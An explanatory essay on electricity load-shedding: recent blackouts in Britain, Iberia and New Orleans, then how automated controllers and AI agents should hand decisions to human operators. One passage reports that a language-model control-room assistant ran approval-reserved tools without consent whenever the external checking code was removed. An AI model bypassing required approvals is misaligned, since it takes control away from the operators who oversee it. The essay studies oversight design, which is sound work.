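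A regulator or city council can reject a feeder list before anyone loses power because of it, but people can object to an operator's order only at the hearings afterwards. Few customers know whether their feeder has a relay, however, which makes advance decisions harder for them to contest.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line was back in service within seconds, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station both lost output, and protective equipment disconnected many small generators. Britain lost nearly 1,900 MW of generation in just over a minute, but its reserves were sized to cover only about 1,000 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected the first block of feeders. About 1.1 million customers lost power, and the distribution companies reconnected them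 within 45 minutes.

The relays stopped the fall in frequency, which an operator could not have done in time, but they also cut off Newcastle Airport. The airport was on a feeder in the first block to be disconnected, and nobody had moved it. No one decided that afternoon that it should lose power before a shopping street.

Any list of feeders goes out of date when a clinic opens, a factory closes, or a site gets rid of its own generator. An operator might notice that the list is wrong, but a relay goes on opening the breaker it was set to open. A company that relies on relays has to keep checking who is on each feeder, because nobody will check during the emergency.

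The amount of load on a feeder also changes. The distribution companies disconnected roughly 900 MW, but investigators found that demand on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW. Small generators on the local networks had also disconnected, some possibly because the relays had opened their feeders. A feeder chosen when it supplied only homes may become a poor choice after a solar farm connects to it, because disconnecting the feeder also cuts off the farm's output.

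Much of the disruption came from a different setting, which shut down dozens of commuter trains around London when frequency dropped below 49 Hz, although the railway still had power. Drivers could not restart some of the trains and had to wait for a technician. The trains' designers had chosen this setting, and the people who planned the load-shedding had apparently not taken it into account.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

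ENTSO-E found that the relays in Spain and Portugal also operated but could not stop a collapse driven by excessive voltage. The high voltage made generators disconnect one after another, and the resulting drop in frequency triggered load-shedding.

Shedding load reduces a shortage of power, but it can also raise voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power because of its voltage and absorbs reactive power because of its current. The net amount that it supplies is approximately

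$$Q = V^2 B - 3 I^2 X$$

where $V$ is the voltage between two of its conductors, $I$ is the current in each conductor, and $B$ and $X$ are electrical properties of the line. When customers disconnect, the current falls. The line then absorbs less reactive power but supplies as much as before, and the surplus pushes voltage up.

A 400 kV line about 100 km long, with typical values of $B$ = 0.00037 siemens and $X$ = 30 ohms, supplies about 59 megavars (the unit of reactive power) at any load. When it carries 600 MW, it absorbs about 67 megavars, so it draws about 8 from the grid. At 300 MW it absorbs only 17, so it adds 42 to the grid.

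Load-shedding therefore probably raised voltage further in Spain and Portugal. It is hard to say by how much, because losing generators also reduced the flow on many lines and removed equipment that had been holding voltage down.

Engineers could set the relays not to shed load when voltage is too high, but frequency would then keep falling, so neither setting is safe once both problems have begun. An operator would have had no time to find a better response, because only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation from France. Engineers had to prevent this kind of collapse earlier, by controlling voltage so that the generators stayed connected.

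### New Orleans, 25 May 2025: the rule behind the order

The operators who cut power around New Orleans had more time, but they also acted under a rule that someone had written in advance.

The area had limited ways to bring power in because a tornado in March had destroyed 19 towers on a 500 kV line from the west. According to MISO, four generating units with a capacity of 2,654 MW were out for planned maintenance, and another eight, totalling 3,867 MW, were out unexpectedly. On the afternoon of 25 May, MISO's software showed that if one more 500 kV line failed, a smaller line near Bogalusa, north of the city, would be badly overloaded.

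Under MISO's *Transmission System Emergency* (2023), operators should begin a study when the software predicts that a single failure would load another line or transformer above 125 percent of its emergency rating. A line with an emergency rating of 400 MW would qualify if the failure pushed its load to 520 MW, or 130 percent.

In the study, the operators simulate the first failure and then remove the most heavily loaded line, as if it had failed too. They recalculate the flows, remove the next one, and repeat until nothing exceeds 125 percent and voltages are acceptable. If the simulated cascade cuts off 1,000 MW of load or more, they declare a temporary critical limit and have 30 minutes to get back within it. If it cuts off less, they end the emergency. If they can't finish the study in 15 minutes, or the calculation doesn't reach a solution, they treat the cascade as real.

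MISO told Louisiana's regulator that it identified the limit at 4:00 p.m., but Entergy reports that the study never reached a solution and that MISO declared the limit for that reason. If Entergy is right, nobody had shown that a cascade would cut off 1,000 MW, and the order followed from a rule about what to do when the software finds no solution. The rule is reasonable because these calculations often fail when the simulated voltage is collapsing, though they can also fail for purely numerical reasons.

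The rule does not account for how likely the first failure is. Suppose the 500 kV line fails twice a year on average. The chance of a failure during the emergency, which lasted about four hours, was then 2 × 4 / 8,760, or about 0.09 percent. Entergy cut off 458 MW. If the average outage lasted three hours, customers went without about 1,400 MWh. By the earlier test, which compares the energy withheld with the energy lost in a blackout, the cut was worthwhile only if it prevented a loss of more than 1.5 million MWh. The blackout of 2003 would have fallen just short of that figure even if all 61,800 MW had stayed off for a full day. A cascade that cut off 1,000 MW for a day would mean a loss of 24,000 MWh.

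This calculation is probably too harsh on the rule. Lines fail more often on hot days when they are heavily loaded, 1,000 MW is only the minimum for declaring the limit, and a long regional blackout does more harm per megawatt-hour than a three-hour outage. Grid companies also have good reason not to let an operator risk a region's supply on a guess about one line. Still, the rule accepts a definite outage for about 100,000 customers to remove what may have been a very small risk, and whoever wrote it made that trade-off long before the outage.

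Entergy also objects to the threshold in MISO's studies, which it understands to be 120 percent. NERC requires the relays that protect lines to tolerate loads of up to 150 percent. If lines stay in service longer than the studies assume, the studies will predict some cascades that would not happen. However, the lines that sagged into trees in Ohio in 2003 failed without reaching their relay limits, which is a reason to use a cautious threshold.

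No other coordinator in North America declares limits like this in real time, according to *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), a consumer group's summary of three inquiries. Most set them in advance so the affected companies can prepare a plan.

### New Orleans: how the priority list dropped out

Before ordering firm load-shedding, MISO's operators can try rerouting power, changing which generators run, or calling on customers with interruptible contracts. About 160 MW of interruptible load was available that day, J.T. Smith of MISO told the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025), but all of it needed more than four hours' notice. Operators would have had to call on it around noon. At 12:56 p.m., MISO was still telling Entergy that rerouting would solve the problem entirely. Households therefore lost power while customers who receive a discount for accepting interruptions kept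 theirs.

MISO's procedure gives operators two ways to order the cut. If there is time, they calculate it from a shift factor, which is the relief on the overloaded line for each megawatt shed at a given place:

$$\text{load to shed} = \frac{\text{relief needed}}{\text{shift factor}}$$

To get 100 MW of relief, operators have to shed 250 MW at a substation with a shift factor of 0.4, but 1,000 MW where it is 0.1. The method is meant to shed as little load as possible. It has no term for hospitals, presumably because the distribution companies are supposed to protect those when they choose which feeders to disconnect.

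If there is no time to calculate, the operators choose the place and the amount "using operator discretion and judgment". MISO's order named an amount and two areas but no substations, which looks more like this second method. The main events, mostly from Entergy's timeline, were these:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | MISO identifies the limit, by its own account |
| 4:20 | MISO orders Entergy to shed 500 MW |
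| 4:25 | Entergy asks about rerouting and learns that MISO has ruled it out |
| 4:30 | MISO orders Cleco to shed 100 MW |
| 4:33 | Entergy's distribution room starts shedding load |
| 4:39 | The distribution room has shed 75 MW; the transmission room takes over |
| 4:53 | The predicted overload falls below 125 percent |
| 5:50 | MISO begins allowing Entergy to restore power |
| 10:41 | The last of Entergy's customers get their power back |

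The distribution room could not use its rotation tool because it contained less than 500 MW of load for the area. Its operators picked feeders by hand and left out the priority customers they had identified. They took six minutes to reach 75 MW, and at that pace they would have reached 500 MW at about 5:13.

Operators in the transmission room then took over. They chose breakers that would relieve the overloaded line the most, carried enough load, and would not cause a new problem elsewhere. These criteria are sensible, but none of them concerns which customers would lose power. Operators chose about five-sixths of the load that Entergy shed in this way.

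A commissioner said that some healthcare centres lost power. The city's water board reported that its treatment works kept running but a few sewage pumping stations were interrupted (SWBNO, 2025). When the commission's chairman suggested that Entergy could have shut down a hospital, Charles Long of Entergy's transmission organisation agreed.

People made all of these choices, but the ranking others had prepared for such a day covered only the first 75 MW. The transmission room operators were in Jackson, Mississippi, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages*. They knew which substations would help because they studied the grid every day, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they knew which ones supplied a clinic.

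Continuing with feeders would have left the region exposed for about 20 minutes longer. At the illustrative rate of two failures a year, the chance of losing the critical line in that time was roughly 1 in 13,000. Given what a cascade could do, people could reasonably disagree about whether the operators should have accepted that risk to keep the healthcare centres running, or were right to abandon the list. The operators had little opportunity to weigh the risk, because they believed they had 30 minutes to clear the overload.

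They did not know when the 30 minutes had begun. Entergy counted from the order at 4:20, so its deadline was 4:50. Smith told the commission that MISO counted from about 4:00, which was 21 minutes before it gave the order. That put the deadline at 4:30, before Entergy had disconnected anyone, and meant that relief came after 53 minutes. MISO's regulators were still reviewing whether it had met the requirement.

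Entergy and MISO each have a fair complaint about the other's account of what went wrong. Entergy blames the short notice and the vague order, and argues that MISO, which has the wider model of the grid, should have named the substations. Entergy apologised in *A message to customers in South Louisiana* (2025) for an outage "not executed in a satisfactory way", but concluded in August that its staff would take the same steps in the same circumstances. MISO says that it followed its procedures and prevented a possible cascade, but accepts that it should have warned people earlier. It also told the commission that load-shedding had been discussed on the Saturday, and planned for in case particular equipment failed.

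Because of those plans, the short notice is less of an excuse for both companies. Long confirmed that Entergy had not prepared for load-shedding that weekend because it expected rerouting to work. Entergy had a predetermined, automated tool for a general shortage but none for an overload like this one. With a day's warning, engineers could have listed the substations with the highest shift factors and marked which of their feeders supplied no critical customers. The operators could then have opened those feeders as a group on Sunday afternoon.

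Entergy has since recommended a similar approach, in which MISO would supply a list of substations and their shift factors with any such order so that the distribution room can apply its ranking. This would move part of the decision from the control room to an earlier stage and would probably give human judgement about customers more influence over the result.

### Who answered for the New Orleans cuts

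City council members called Entergy and MISO to a meeting nine days later and wanted to know how the customers had been chosen, according to Axios' *New Orleans council to grill Entergy on rolling blackouts* (2025). The council regulates Entergy New Orleans, while the state commission regulates Entergy Louisiana. Both companies had cut customers off on the same order, but people on either side of the city boundary had to take their questions to different regulators.

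Neither body regulates MISO, which gave the order and wrote the threshold rule. When a commissioner asked whether MISO owed anything to businesses that had lost a night's income, its representative, Todd Hillman, answered that MISO was a nonprofit with no retail customers and no means of paying the businesses. The commission can make a utility refund some costs if an audit finds that the utility managed a power station badly, but that would do little for a restaurant owner whose complaint is about which substation served the restaurant.

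These questions would have been easier to raise beforehand. Entergy reclassifies its feeders every year, and the council could have asked to see the resulting list. It could also have asked how much of the list would still apply under a sudden order to shed load, and what Entergy would do if rerouting failed. But it had no particular reason to ask, because hardly anyone outside the companies knew that the list might not apply.

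### Controllers that learn which load to shed

At the June hearing, Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan asked how much of the load-shedding had been automatic and whether AI had played a role. He worried that software might lack empathy in deciding where outages occur. Hillman replied that MISO runs computer simulations, but that trained people check the results and talk to other operators before acting (Louisiana Public Service Commission). People were in charge throughout, including when the healthcare centres lost power.

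A learned controller might do better, since it could compare thousands of combinations of feeders in the time an operator needs to make a phone call. Whether it would spare a clinic depends on its objective, which people also set in advance. A common way to write the problem is to choose the load $s_i$ to shed at each place $i$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i s_i \ge R$$

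Here $R$ is the relief that the overloaded line needs, $f_i$ is the shift factor at location $i$, and $w_i$ is the penalty weight for each megawatt shed there. The solution with the lowest total penalty sheds load first where $w_i / f_i$ is lowest, so customers are more likely to lose power if their location has a low weight or a high shift factor.

Suppose three substations supply 40 MW each and the line needs 20 MW of relief. The first supplies a clinic and has a shift factor of 0.5. The second supplies homes, at 0.4, and the third supplies shops, at 0.2. Homes and shops have a weight of 1. The result depends on the weight given to the clinic's substation:

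| Weight for the clinic's substation | Shed there | Homes | Shops | Total shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 40 MW |
| 2 | 8 MW | 40 MW | 0 MW | 48 MW |
| 3 | 0 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW | 60 MW |

With equal weights, the program cuts off only the clinic's substation, because that relieves the line most. An engineer might double the clinic's weight, thinking this makes it twice as important, but the clinic would still be at risk. With a weight of 3, the program spares the clinic but cuts off half the shops.

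Even then the protection is limited. If the line needs 30 MW of relief, shedding all the homes and shops provides only 24 MW, so the program also sheds 12 MW at the clinic's substation. The engineer could forbid cuts there, but then the program would have no solution and the line would stay overloaded. Someone has to decide in advance whether cutting power at the clinic's substation is worse than leaving the line overloaded.

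The design by Zhou and Zhu gives each load centre its own neural network, trained to imitate an optimisation. Any weights in the original optimisation would shape the solutions that the networks learn from, but the trained networks don't store those weights as numbers that someone can look up and edit. To give a new dialysis clinic priority, the company has to change the optimisation and retrain the network, or add a separate rule that overrides its output. Much like a relay, and unlike an operator, a network that receives only local voltages and flows also cannot detect that a hospital's generator failed this morning.

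Other researchers train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions on a simulated grid and receives a score. The score typically includes one penalty for low voltage and another for each megawatt shed. The larger the voltage penalty is relative to the shedding penalty, the earlier the controller learns to cut customers off. An engineer may adjust the two penalties until training works well, without thinking of this as a decision about who loses power. If every megawatt carries the same penalty, training does not teach the controller to favor a nursing home over a car park.

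At present, the engineers who build such a controller would most likely set its weights, since nobody else would know they exist. Relay settings are easier to review than these weights. NERC and the European Commission publish the required frequencies and percentages, and a regulator can understand "5 percent of load at 48.8 Hz" without running any software. A weight of 2 or 3 means little to someone who doesn't know the shift factors.

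Regulators should therefore review what a controller does as well as its weights. A company could run the controller on a few hundred simulated emergencies, including the conditions of 25 May 2025, and report how often each district and each critical customer would lose power. The body that can question the feeder ranking could then question these results and ask for different weights. Repeating these tests every year and after any retraining would make sense. Some details may have to stay confidential, because a list of the most effective breakers to open would help an attacker, but a regulator can examine them in private.

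A neural network's decisions can also depart from the weights that a regulator approved, especially in conditions unlike its training data. Companies should record the network's inputs during a real event so that engineers can later solve the original optimisation and compare the two answers. If the exact solution would also have cut off the clinic, the people who approved the weights have to defend them. If it would have spared the clinic, the fault lies in the network or its training, and the company that deployed it has to explain why its tests missed the error.

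## How an automated system decides what to hand over

Even if a regulator has approved a controller's weights, a grid company may not want the controller to make every load-shedding decision alone. Engineers can program it to pass some decisions to the operator, which computer scientists call deferral. The controller needs a rule for choosing which decisions to pass on, and it must apply that rule before anyone in the control room has looked at the problem.

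Engineers can write the rule for handing over decisions in four main ways. They can list the actions that always need a person, set limits on an action's predicted consequences, set a minimum for the system's confidence, or train the system to predict whether the operator would do better.

### A fixed list of reserved actions

Under a fixed list, the system never takes certain actions without an operator's approval. A company could let its controller adjust generators by itself but require approval for every command that disconnects firm load. Operators know in advance which decisions will reach them, and an auditor can check the list without understanding the software.

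In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built such a list into a control-room assistant and tested it on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns an operator's typed request into a call to one of nine permitted tools. Ordinary software that the model cannot bypass then checks the call. Three tools need approval, one that simulates the loss of a line and two that start forecasts. Each approval covers a single use of one tool, with exactly the settings the operator saw.

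In a test with four language models, the rule that reserved tools need a person's approval held in all 1,416 runs. When the researchers removed the checking software, the model ran those tools without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The restriction therefore needs to be in ordinary code outside the model. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the person to respond.

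A list sorts actions by type, but the harm they do depends on the circumstances. None of the three reserved tools in the Greek assistant changes the flow of power. Opening a breaker for a line repair does. A list that reserves load-shedding but not switching would let a controller open the breaker without asking, even if this later forces a cut to a nursing home. If the company also reserves all switching, operators will spend much of their shift approving routine requests.

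### A threshold on predicted consequences

A controller can simulate each action and hand the decision to an operator if the predicted effects are serious, whatever the type of action. A company might require a person for any cut that exceeds 50 MW, disconnects a critical customer or is likely to last more than two hours. The controller could then shed 30 MW from ordinary feeders for an hour by itself, but it would have to hand over the decision if one of those feeders supplied a dialysis clinic.

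Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a check of this kind on a small simulated grid. If $x$ is the present state of the grid and $a$ is a proposed action, the software calculates the predicted state $\hat f(x,a)$ and releases the action only if

$$\hat f(x,a) \in S$$

where $S$ is the set of acceptable states. In these states the grid is still in one piece, lines and generators are within their ratings, and the load shed is within two limits, one for the total and one for critical customers. If the prediction falls outside $S$, the software does nothing, reports which limits the action would have broken, and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller. A cut within both limits goes ahead without anyone's approval.

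The check depends on accurate data. The software released 5.6 percent of the unsafe actions when actual demand at each point differed from the measured figure by up to 20 percent, and 30 percent when every line could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed. Errors in demand partly cancel out across a grid, but these errors in line ratings all made the grid look stronger than it was. Engineers can add safety margins, but the software would then also block some safe actions. The simulation also ignored voltage, so it would have missed the danger that load-shedding posed in Spain and Portugal.

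Even with perfect data, a threshold applied to one action at a time misses harm that accumulates. A controller with a 50 MW limit could cut 45 MW from the same district ten times in a summer without consulting an operator. A company can prevent this by also limiting how many hours each feeder can be disconnected in a year. The limit on critical customers is harder to correct because the company doesn't know about many of the people who depend on medical equipment at home.

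### A threshold on the system's own confidence

A controller can also act when it is confident and hand the decision to an operator when it isn't. For example, a controller with a 90 percent threshold might consider shedding three feeders to clear an overload. It would shed them if it estimated a 97 percent chance of success, but hand over the decision if it estimated 70 percent. Unlike a list, this method can catch situations that nobody foresaw.

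RTE held a public competition on this idea in 2021. In its earlier contests, called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), competitors submitted software agents that ran a simulated grid by themselves. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the new edition, in which an agent could also send an alarm when it had low confidence in its actions.

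The grid was a third of a standard 118-node test network. Each agent ran it for 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations, which gave it more than 70,000 possible actions, or change the output of power stations at greater cost. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long also disconnected, which could start a cascade. A week ended as soon as any customer lost power, so an agent could not shed a little load to save the rest.

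An alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid. The organisers considered 35 minutes' warning ideal, since an operator would need time to study the problem. They ignored alarms raised less than ten minutes before a failure as too late, and those raised more than an hour before as too vague.

To discourage constant alarms, they gave each agent an attention budget, $\alpha$, which stood for the operator's available attention. It changed at every step $t$:

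$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{after an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 five-minute steps, so the budget recovered by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row but would then have to wait 16 hours to send another.

Operating cost made up 70 percent of the final score and alarms the other 30 percent. An agent earned 100 alarm points for getting through a week without a blackout. If a blackout followed a valid alarm, the agent earned up to 100 points, depending on the timing and on whether it had named the right area. It lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm.

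The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine alarms named the right area. In the three blackouts the winner failed to predict, its last alarm came ten minutes before the collapse. Such late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. The runner-up missed one blackout because it sent its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget.

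The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up combined simple rules with a trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm was, and could send one when the estimate passed 70 percent. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

They also tried a simple alarm rule on two other agents, both of which failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warning of 14 blackouts for an agent that never acted, but only 10 for an agent that took sensible corrective action. Simulating further line failures raised these figures to 21 and 13. The outcome of an uncorrected overload is easy to predict, but a capable agent fixes the obvious problems and then fails for less obvious reasons. Improving a controller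 may therefore make its remaining failures harder to predict.

No operator took part in the competition, and an alarm did not transfer control to anyone. The results therefore show how well software could predict its own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented them. A confidence threshold also would not identify sensitive decisions, such as which of two equally effective feeders to disconnect.

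### Learned deferral

Low confidence is a good reason to hand over a decision only if the operator is likely to do better. Learned deferral therefore compares how well the system and the operator are each likely to do. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character-recognition software that could decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues modelled what happens when the software declines and a fallible person takes over. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a practical way to train such a system.

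The system has two parts. A classifier $h$ looks at a situation $x$ and chooses an answer $h(x)$. A rejector $r$ decides whether to use that answer, in which case $r(x) = 0$, or to defer to the person, in which case $r(x) = 1$. If $y$ is the right answer and $m$ is the person's answer, training aims to minimise

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\Big]$$

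The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement after it is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all situations. The loss is therefore the rate of mistakes, counting the classifier's when the system acts and the person's when it defers. To minimise it, the classifier should choose the likeliest answer, and the system should defer whenever

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k}\, P(y = k \mid x)$$

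The left side is the probability that the person is right in this situation, and the right side is the probability that the classifier's best answer is right. In practice, Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and rewards the system for choosing it in cases the person got right.

Suppose a controller has to choose which substation to disconnect under the company's rules. It estimates a 90 percent chance that its choice is right, but operators get such cases right 97 percent of the time, so it defers to them. In a more unusual case, its estimate is only 60 percent, but operators are right half the time, so it acts. A controller that handed over every case below 90 percent confidence would have deferred in the second case, making a mistake more likely.

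An operator's accuracy also changes during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers less as that accuracy drops. In an image-labelling test with a simulated expert, this raised the combined accuracy of the system and the expert from 90.4 to 93.7 percent. They also cite two other projects from 2026. Zhang and colleagues model how accuracy changes as work accumulates, and Montreuil and colleagues' method allows for changes in which experts are available, as happens when a control room changes shift.

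It is doubtful whether grid companies could train such a system for load-shedding. Mou and colleagues used tens of thousands of images, whereas many operators have never ordered a cut in a real emergency. Simulator exercises could supply more cases, but people may behave differently when they know nobody will lose power. A system that rarely defers also can't detect when an expert has recovered or improved, because it gets the expert's results only on the cases it hands over. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. A grid company should do that in exercises, since it would be hard to justify giving a real emergency to someone the system predicts will do worse.

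### When waiting is worth the risk

The learning-to-defer loss gives every mistake the same weight and leaves out the time it takes to ask a person. During an overload, that delay may matter more than the difference in accuracy between the operator and the system.

Suppose cutting the wrong feeders would cost $20 million. If the system acts alone, it cuts the wrong ones with probability 0.10, so the expected cost is $2 million. An operator would lower the probability to 0.03 and the expected cost to $0.6 million. But while the operator is deciding, another line may fail and start a cascade that costs $1 billion.

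| Risk of a cascade while waiting | Expected cost of waiting | Total if the system defers | Total if it acts | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 million | $5.6 million | $2 million | Act |
| 0.14% | $1.4 million | $2 million | $2 million | Equal |
| 0.05% | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | $2 million | Defer |

More generally, let $p_s$ and $p_o$ be the probabilities that the system and the operator make the mistake, $C$ its cost, $K$ the cost of a cascade and $q$ the risk of one during the wait. The system should defer when

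$$q < \frac{(p_s - p_o)\,C}{K}$$

If the risk grows by 0.01 percentage points a minute, it reaches the break-even level of 0.14 percent after 14 minutes. The system can therefore defer with a time limit, giving the operator 14 minutes to decide before it acts.

In the emergency around New Orleans, the chance of losing the critical line in an extra 20 minutes was about 0.008 percent, assuming the illustrative rate of two line failures a year. With the costs in the example, waiting for a better choice of feeders would have been well worth it, even if a cascade had cost $10 billion.

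However, the answer depends heavily on $q$ and $K$, which are the hardest quantities to estimate. If a cascade would cost $5 billion, the break-even risk falls to 0.028 percent, and the system should act even in the last row of the table. Whoever chooses $K$ therefore strongly influences how often operators get to decide.

### Confidence without standing

The formula also assumes that people agree on which feeders are the wrong ones. If the system improved until it picked the wrong feeders only 1 percent of the time, compared with the operator's 3 percent, then under the formula it should never defer to the operator, even if waiting carried no risk.

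Engineers can measure a system's 1 percent chance of error only against some ranking of feeders. Perhaps nobody with authority has decided whether a nursing home with its own generator should lose power before a block of flats without one. In that case, the system can be 99 percent sure which cut would do less harm under its weighting and still lack the authority to impose that loss on the people affected, just as a surgeon who is almost certain that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

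A controller should check whether an approved rule covers the choice before it compares its accuracy with the operator's. If one does, the calculation of costs and delay is a reasonable guide. If none does and there is time, a person should decide, perhaps someone more senior than the operator, because the operator may not have clear authority over the choice either. If there is no time, the company needs a default that somebody approved beforehand.

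### What current systems reserve for people

After the competition, Marot (2022) wrote that such agents would not run a grid by themselves and that the aim was an assistant that gave operators control. The winners of the 2022 contest adapted their agent to this role (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*). When a line is about to overload, the software produces a ranked list of remedies in under three seconds. The operator can simulate them and must confirm one before anything happens. The researchers also tested the agent's switching plans against wind output that differed from the forecast. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few made it much worse, which is a good reason to have someone check them.

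*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which software can also sort situations for people to solve and attaches a confidence level to each recommendation.

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic, covers a wider range of arrangements. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide work between the operator and the system. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the system can analyse the situation and suggest actions, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, the operator and the system can both act and must keep each other informed. Under "full AI-based control", the system performs simple, well-understood functions on its own, while the operator coordinates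 those functions and can take more detailed control if something fails.

In the framework, the choice among these depends on the circumstances and on regulators' demands for human oversight. The framework does not mention load-shedding. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply it to GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. GridOptions works only under full human control. It gives operators several plans for relieving congestion within the next 24 hours, with the advantages and disadvantages of each.

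Some researchers give language models more freedom, though so far only in simulation. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a language model plans how to correct overloads and voltage problems. It is instructed to try switching first, then batteries, and to curtail load last. Software carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the grid, and another program approves or reverses the result. No person approves the cuts. The smallest model almost never curtailed load and solved only 44 percent of the cases, and the two results may be connected.

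GridDebugAgent, from Rojas, Albassam and colleagues' *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), diagnoses and tries to repair problems caused by the loss of equipment. In tests it repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violated limits by 52 percent. Every number it reports must come from a trusted engineering program and pass a check, which prevents invented figures but doesn't help decide who should lose power.

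Other projects give AI less direct control over the grid. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to suggest line openings that would reduce load-shedding during wildfire shutoffs. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, propose agents for planning studies and for training new operators.

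| System | Can it cut load? | Who approves its actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Greek control-room assistant (Mylonas and colleagues) | No | Operator, for three of nine tools |
| Contest winners' adviser (Fuxjäger and colleagues) | No | Operator, every time |
| GridOptions (Leyli-abadi and colleagues) | No | Operator, every time |
| TwinGridShield (Rafy) | Yes | Software within set limits; operator or certified controller beyond them |
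| Grid-Agent (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, as a last resort | Software |
| Networks at load centres (Zhou and Zhu) | Yes | Nobody at the time |

None of these systems has a general rule that reserves load-shedding for people. Some can cut load without an operator's approval, at least up to a limit, and the ones that leave the operator in charge have no means of cutting it. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found that papers on grid agents rarely specify who must approve which actions, and it calls for explicit authorisation barriers on high-impact ones. Such a barrier would not be technically difficult to add for load-shedding, since a company could put it on a list like the one in the Greek assistant.

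### Late handovers, too many alerts and silence

A handover has to leave the operator enough time to understand the problem and act on it. Suppose a company has 30 minutes to clear an overload, opening the breakers takes 8 minutes, and an operator needs 12 minutes to study the options. The system must hand over within the first 10 minutes. If it hands over only when its confidence drops after 25 minutes of trying remedies, the operator has 5 minutes left, which is not enough even to open the breakers.

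A system's confidence may not drop until the emergency is well under way, as the winning agent's late alarms suggest. Al-Refai and colleagues note that GAIA, a language model that advises dispatchers and leaves the final decision to them, could also give correct recommendations too late or with too little urgency in rare events.

Delay is especially harmful if one error leads to another. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an AI agent whose mistakes temporarily raise the chance of further mistakes. Human supervision weakens this effect, but supervision and each change of control cost money. They suggest that if people detect errors late, more errors can build up before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more worthwhile. Their experiments used synthetic data and assumed prompt detection, so they did not test this.

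A system can reduce the problem by warning operators before it is clear whether they will be needed. In New Orleans, Entergy's staff would have had three hours to choose feeders if they had been warned at 1 p.m. that they would need to cut several hundred megawatts if rerouting failed.

But early warnings mean more alerts. A controller that checks the grid every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If 2 percent of them produce a false alarm, the operator receives about 173 false alarms in a month. If the operator is needed only once that month, almost every alert will waste their time, and they will reasonably start to ignore the alerts. Staying within the competition's allowance of 1.5 alarms a day would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent.

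A strict limit on alerts is risky because a system that has reached it cannot alert operators when it needs their help. A company could apply the limit only to low-confidence warnings and exempt decisions that the software has no authority to make. It could also group related alerts, so that one failed line produces a single message instead of twenty.

In the Greek assistant, a request that nobody answers expires after 300 seconds by default, and the action does not run. This is sensible for a forecast, which the operator can request again, but when a critical line is overloaded, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

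Engineers call a system human-in-the-loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and human-on-the-loop if it acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. For an urgent overload, a company could combine the two. In the 30-minute example, the system would ask the operator by minute 10 and call a second person if there was no reply by minute 15. If nobody had answered by minute 22, the last moment when the breakers could still open in time, it would start shedding load. After someone approves, it should also confirm that load has fallen, which did not happen at Con Edison in 1977.

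The automatic cut should follow a list people have already approved, even if the system has calculated one it rates higher. Otherwise the software would have the most discretion in the worst emergencies, when operators are too busy to reply. Restoration usually allows more time, so if nobody responds when the system asks which district to reconnect next, it can follow the approved order and keep calling until someone answers.

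## What meaningful human control requires

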